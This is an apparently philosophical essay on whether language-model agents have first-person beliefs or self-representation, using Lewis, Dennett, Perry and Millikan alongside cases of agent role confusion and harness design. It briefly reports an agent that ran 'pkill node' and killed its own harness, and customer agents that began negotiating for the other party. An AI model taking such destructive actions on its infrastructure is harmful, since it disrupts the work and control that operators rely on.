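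In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) point out that an agent can say the right things about itself even when the facts that should guide it aren't all active as it chooses an action. Suppose that "You are agent 7" is in the agent's input at the start of a job, and "Agent 7 may not delete files" appears an hour later, after the harness has dropped the first line. Both facts were present during the job, but never at the same step. Perrier and Bennett propose two scores that could be calculated from records of what the harness did. One measures whether the facts are present within the same stretch of time, and the other, which is stricter, measures whether they are active together at a single step.

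They say that such facts must be active together to guide an action jointly, but that this isn't sufficient. Shekkizhar and colleagues' customer agents had both their role and their goals in the system prompt, and many still began to speak for the hotel, which suggests that having the facts in the input isn't enough.

### Perry, Millikan or neither

If "Your name is agent 7" led an agent to repair its own mistakes, Perry could say that it now believed "I am agent 7". Millikan could say that it had connected the name in the log with a self-name it already used to guide its actions. Both would expect the line to help, so an improvement wouldn't favour either view. The word "your" doesn't show which of them is right, because the numbers that identify which robot a shared network is controlling include no pronoun.

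The role field in the negotiations is weaker evidence for Millikan than it first appears. An agent could describe its role as "customer" and never use the word "I", but the field itself works rather like an indexical, since it always stands for the role of whichever agent is filling it in. The field may also have worked for a reason unrelated to the self, since writing the role just before the message puts a reminder close to the words it should affect. To test this, the researchers could have the harness insert the same word automatically, or require each agent to state its partner's role instead of its own. If "partner: hotel" worked just as well, the agents would have needed help telling the two parties apart, and might not have lacked a special representation of themselves.

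Giving the agent a false name would be a more informative test of how it reads the log. Suppose an engineer tells agent 7 that it is agent 4, while its conversation still contains the call that overwrote the file. If it repairs the file anyway, its record of what it has done matters more than the name. If it leaves the file for agent 7 to repair, the name has overridden that record. The engineer could then repeat the test with "agent: 4" in place of "Your name is agent 4". If the bare entry misled the agent just as often, a label without a pronoun would be enough to control which agent it treats as itself, as Millikan would expect. Perry's defenders could still say that the network turns the label into an I-belief, but they would then have to explain how such a belief differs from a label that the agent acts on.

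## Whether a mechanism with no self-representation has first-person beliefs

Some theories of belief don't distinguish acting on a label in the right way from having a first-person belief. They also attribute first-person beliefs to machines that have no label for themselves. If one of these theories is correct, the corridor robot with one bit of memory isn't a counterexample to the indexical claim, because it has first-person beliefs.

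### Beliefs that predict behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can calculate its behavior from its physical make-up. We can rely on its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

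*Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. By 1981 Dennett held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity, and that it has whatever beliefs the most predictive interpretation includes. He thinks complex believers must have a rich internal organisation, but his definition doesn't require a system to contain a symbol for itself. One of his examples is a clam, which keeps its shell shut for as long as it believes there is danger about. That belief has to concern the clam's own surroundings, because danger to a clam on another beach would be no reason for this one to stay shut.

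In *The Origins of Selves*, Dennett (1989) discusses a still simpler case, the hungry lobster that doesn't eat itself. He calls this self-regard, and says that engineers can build fairly simple robots that have it and so retreat from danger, look for shelter and renew their supply of energy. The lobster's self is an organisation that tends to distinguish, control and preserve one portion of the world, not a part inside the lobster. The language agent that ran `pkill node` and ended its own harness made roughly the mistake that lobsters avoid. A harness that refuses such commands would give the agent some self-regard without adding anything to what the model represents.

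Dennett doesn't conclude that such creatures represent themselves. A hermit crab's design ensures that it finds a shell, so in a very weak sense the design tacitly represents the crab as having one. But the crab doesn't represent itself as having a shell, because its design already ensures that it gets one and no one else needs to know. Together, the two papers suggest that a creature can have beliefs about its own situation without representing itself. Whether to call those beliefs first-personal depends on what "first-personal" means, and Lewis's theory offers one precise definition.

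### Every belief as a belief about oneself

Lewis extends self-ascription to beliefs that seem to have nothing to do with the believer. To believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is, on his account, to ascribe to oneself the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Every proposition corresponds to exactly one such property, so replacing propositions with properties loses no information. Other properties, such as living on the tallest mountain, belong to only some inhabitants of a world, so no proposition corresponds to them. Since properties can serve as the objects of every belief and propositions can't, Lewis uses properties throughout, which makes every belief *de se*.

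The servers show how this works. Suppose that only server B's disk is full in world w₁, and only server A's in world w₂. Each server has one agent, also called A or B. We can then represent a belief by the set of agents, each in a world, that the believer might be:

- "Server B's disk is full": {(w₁, A), (w₁, B)}
- "My server's disk is full": {(w₁, B), (w₂, A)}

An agent with only the belief about server B has settled which world it is in but not which agent it is. An agent with both beliefs has ruled out every possibility except (w₁, B), so it takes itself to be agent B.

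None of this requires a symbol for oneself. In a course handout, Holton (2005) points out that Lewis puts the *de se* element in the attitude, not its content. *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) adds that self-ascribing a property isn't ascribing it to a self the way one might ascribe it to someone else. So the believer never has to pick out an individual and recognise it as itself. If the corridor robot has beliefs at all, then on Lewis's theory, having its two values at the east wall amounts to self-ascribing the property of being there.

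But the theory also makes François's impersonal beliefs *de se*. When he believes that François is about to be shot, he ascribes to himself the property of inhabiting a world where François is about to be shot. Anais ascribes the same property to herself and doesn't duck. A follower of Lewis has to explain the difference between them by appealing to a narrower class of beliefs, those that ascribe a property only some inhabitants of a world have.

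Robbie's map gives positions measured from the centre of the earth, so it doesn't distinguish Robbie from anything else in the world. It does distinguish times, because it shows where the book is now. Lewis treats the stages of a person's life as separate bearers of properties, and only some of Robbie's stages exist while the book is at those coordinates. So the map has narrowly *de se* content about time but none about which robot Robbie is. This agrees with Morgan's view that "now" is harder to do without than "I".

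In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) argue that belief can't be a relation to properties, because this would make some beliefs impossible to communicate. In their example, Lingens, the amnesiac in the Stanford library, might for all he knows be Lauben, another amnesiac in the building, or Harold, an amnesiac at Harvard in a different possible world. Lauben believes that he himself is either Lauben in the actual world or Harold in the other one. Caie and Ninan ask what Lingens could believe while knowing that, in believing it, he agrees with Lauben.

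1. Suppose Lingens ascribes to himself a different property from the one Lauben does. If he is in fact Lauben, he then has a different opinion from Lauben's. He can't rule this out.
2. Suppose he ascribes the same property. If he is in fact Harold, his belief is true, but the same belief would be false of Lauben in Harold's world, and two people don't agree if one is right and the other wrong. He can't rule this out either.
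3. So there is nothing Lingens could believe and know that he was agreeing with Lauben.

Caie and Ninan find this implausible, because people who are unsure who they are can still understand others. They conclude that belief relates us to propositions, though they keep self-ascription as a separate psychological relation to properties. If they are right, showing that a machine has beliefs does not settle whether any of them are first-personal in an interesting sense.

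### True by definition

Cappelen and Dever deny that Robbie has first-person beliefs, unless "first-person beliefs" just means whatever beliefs produce action. On that reading, they accept the claim that action needs first-person beliefs, but only as an "uninteresting definitional tautology".

Lewis's theory leads to a similar result for a different reason. If every belief is *de se* and every action needs a belief, then every action needs a *de se* belief. This conclusion doesn't depend on what shoppers or robots are like. It also can't explain why Perry's shopper stopped, because on this theory all his beliefs were already *de se* while he was following the trail.

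The charge of triviality is less fair to Lewis, who didn't define *de se* belief as whatever produces action. He adopted his theory to account for what the two gods don't know and to give all beliefs one kind of object. If Caie and Ninan's objection works, the theory is false, and a tautology can't be false. So a follower of Lewis can say that the link between *de se* belief and action is a real consequence of a substantive theory, though not the link that Perry's examples seemed to reveal.

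Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, describes another way to find a first-person belief behind every action, which is to suppose that the proper form of practical reasoning is always "If I do this, then that will happen; I want that to happen; so I should do this". He finds the idea interesting and not wholly implausible, but doubts that it would tell us anything about what first-person beliefs are. Explanations of this form also always include a conditional belief, one with "if" in it, and nobody thinks this reveals something special about the contents of conditional beliefs.

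A definition based on language would avoid triviality. According to Cappelen and Dever, Torre uses "*de se* belief" for roughly those beliefs that people are disposed to report with first-person pronouns, and sceptics can agree that there are such beliefs. This definition excludes lobsters and simple machines such as Robbie because they can't report anything, which has little to do with how they act. It also includes language models too easily, since they would have a *de se* belief whenever they expressed a belief while playing a character in a story.

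### Mistakes as a test

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter condition for belief in general. Under this condition, we are entitled to explain an animal's behaviour by its desire for food and its beliefs about how to get it when no single mechanistic explanation covers just that range of behaviour. The animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different things it senses, and these cases are united by the aim of getting food.

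We can adapt this condition to first-person beliefs by saying that a system has one only if attributing one to it predicts a range of behaviour, including mistakes, that no equally simple description without it would predict. The range must include mistakes because good wiring explains success just as well as a belief does. The comparison is limited to equally simple descriptions because a complete physical description would predict every mistake. Dennett imagines Martians who predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. He says they would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

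A thermostat fails the test for first-person beliefs. If someone puts a lamp beside it, it turns the boiler off and the room gets cold. We could predict this by assuming that the thermostat believes its room is warm, or from the fact that its switch opens when the sensor reaches 20 degrees. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Dennett remarks that its state concerns this boiler only because it is attached to this boiler.

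Dennett then imagines an improved device that can see people shivering, buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, and knows enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. If we installed it in Lisbon and told it that it was in Winnipeg, it might order too much fuel, check the windows for draughts and distrust a mild temperature reading. Unlike a rule about a switch, a false belief about where it is would explain all these mistakes together.

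Pengi comes closer to passing than the ordinary thermostat. Suppose a version of it followed its own penguin with a marker, and the game had a second penguin that the program didn't control. If the marker slipped onto the second penguin, the program would steer its own penguin in ways that would save the other one. We could predict this whole pattern by saying that the program thinks it is the other penguin or, just as briefly, that the marker is on the wrong penguin and every rule measures from the marker. The same is true of Robbie with the wrong label on its map. Both systems represent the body they control, but we can explain their mistakes without attributing first-person beliefs to them.

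Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes a mistake that could come from lacking a first-person belief. An AI system might know that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but send none because it doesn't know that it is one of them. To test whether a first-person belief is involved, we would have to see how the mistake changes when something else changes, such as the agent's job. For example, if agent 7 wrongly believes it is agent 4, we would expect it to ignore a log entry about agent 7 when its job is to repair its own mistakes, but investigate that entry when its job is to check everyone else's work. An agent following a rule such as "skip lines about agent 7" would ignore the entry in both cases.

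An agent that behaved like this across different tools and wordings would pass the test. But Ward warns that language models sometimes change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt. If agent 7 accepted its false number in one phrasing and ignored it in another, separate facts about the phrasings would explain its behaviour better than a belief would. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the belief was indexical, because one of Millikan's self-names would produce the same mistakes.

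The test makes first-person belief a matter of degree, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar view of agency. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different extents, including representing its surroundings and its own state, having goals, planning, and learning from unexpected results. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent of a limited kind if it learns a map of the room and switches itself on when there is dust. If such a machine does act, and its mistakes can be explained without first-person beliefs, then it is a counterexample to a nontrivial version of the indexical claim. Anyone who rejects the example needs a reason to think the vacuum cleaner doesn't act, other than its lack of first-person beliefs.

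### Who the believer is

To apply the test, we need to know which system we are testing. Ward asks which entity would be the person if a model such as GPT-4 met the conditions for personhood, and whether each copy of its weights would be a separate person or the same one. The same question arises about beliefs, even if no machine is a person. For an agent on server B, there are at least four candidates for the entity that has the beliefs.

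| Possible believer | What it could believe about its own server | Where the harness is |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Nothing specific, since one network serves many machines at once | Outside |
| One running conversation | That it is on server B, if the text so far makes it act accordingly | Outside |
| The character the model plays | Whatever the character's words and choices imply | Outside |
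| Model and harness together | Also whatever the harness records and uses | Inside |

The trained network is a poor candidate for beliefs about a particular job. It can run in two conversations at once, so if it were the believer, it could believe both that its disk was full and that it was nearly empty. At most, it could have beliefs that hold in every conversation, such as which company trained it.

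The conversation and the character are harder to distinguish, because one character usually lasts the whole conversation. But when a customer's agent began to negotiate like the hotel, the character changed while the conversation continued. If the conversation is the believer, it became confused about its own role, which is a mistake about oneself. If the character is the believer, there was no such mistake, because a customer stopped speaking and a hotel took over, and neither was confused.

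Some of what Dennett writes about human selves supports treating the character as the believer. He thinks the stories people tell about themselves encourage an audience to suppose that a single agent is speaking. He calls this supposed agent a centre of narrative gravity, which is an abstraction and not a thing in the brain. A language model's text has a similar effect on its readers. But an agent that works through silent tool calls tells very little of a story, and we may still want to explain why it chose one file and not another. For that purpose, the running conversation seems the better candidate, since it contains the information that the next call depends on.

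The case for counting the harness as well resembles what Cappelen and Dever say about companies. On their view, Apple knows Samsung's earnings if a company file records them or if an employee's job is to keep track of them. If that employee happens to know IBM's earnings, but not as part of the job, Apple doesn't know them. Similarly, if a harness records the name of its machine and uses the record to decide where each request should run, the model and harness together know which machine they are on, even if the model has never received the name. If no part of the system ever opened the file containing the name, the system wouldn't know it, just as Apple doesn't know IBM's earnings.

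### Nerves or assistants

Whether we count the harness as part of the agent can determine whether the agent is a counterexample to the self-representation claim. Suppose a harness checks the server named in a request to delete logs against the name of its own machine. If the harness is outside the agent, like one of Stobs's assistants, the agent got the logs deleted without representing itself. If the harness is part of the agent, like nerves, the agent represents which machine it is on, and that representation guided the deletion. A harness that runs every command on its own machine, without comparing names, has no such representation, so an agent with this design acts without representing itself wherever we draw the boundary.

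Where we draw the agent's boundary also affects how we describe a fault. Suppose an engineer redirects the agent's commands to server A. If the routing system is outside the agent, the agent made the same request as before and the routing system sent it to the wrong server. If the routing system is part of the agent, the engineer has changed the agent itself, much like crossing the nerves to a person's hands.

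Dennett offers the slogan "You are what you control and care for", which he admits needs refinement. He includes a beaver's dam within the beaver's boundary, although the beaver controls its dam less directly than its limbs. It also controls its limbs less directly than the nerve signals that move them, and Dennett thinks it would be absurd to draw the boundary inside the limbs. This gives us a reason not to exclude the harness merely because the model controls its own text more directly. By itself, though, the same reasoning could lead us to include the disk, the network and the website at the other end. Caring has to set the limit, and if a model does nothing to protect or repair its harness, we have little reason to include the harness.

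Cappelen and Dever would give the contrast less weight, because they compare systems in our brains to Stobs's assistants. They also discuss a weaker claim, that every action needs a first-person belief in someone somewhere, such as the god who moves François, but they doubt it would be interesting, since almost any belief might then have the required connection to action. A critic who looks for a self-representation anywhere between the model and the disk faces the same problem, because the disk's controller needs records to delete a file, and nobody would call those records the agent's beliefs about itself.

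We should use the same boundary for the agent's actions as for its beliefs. If the agent that deletes the logs is the model and harness together, we have to look for self-representation in both. If the agent is the conversation alone, the harness's record of its machine's name doesn't count as the agent's belief, but we then have to explain why the deletion is the conversation's action and not just a result of its request. The corridor robot doesn't raise this difficulty, because its sensor, memory and motors clearly belong to one machine. None of them records which machine it is.
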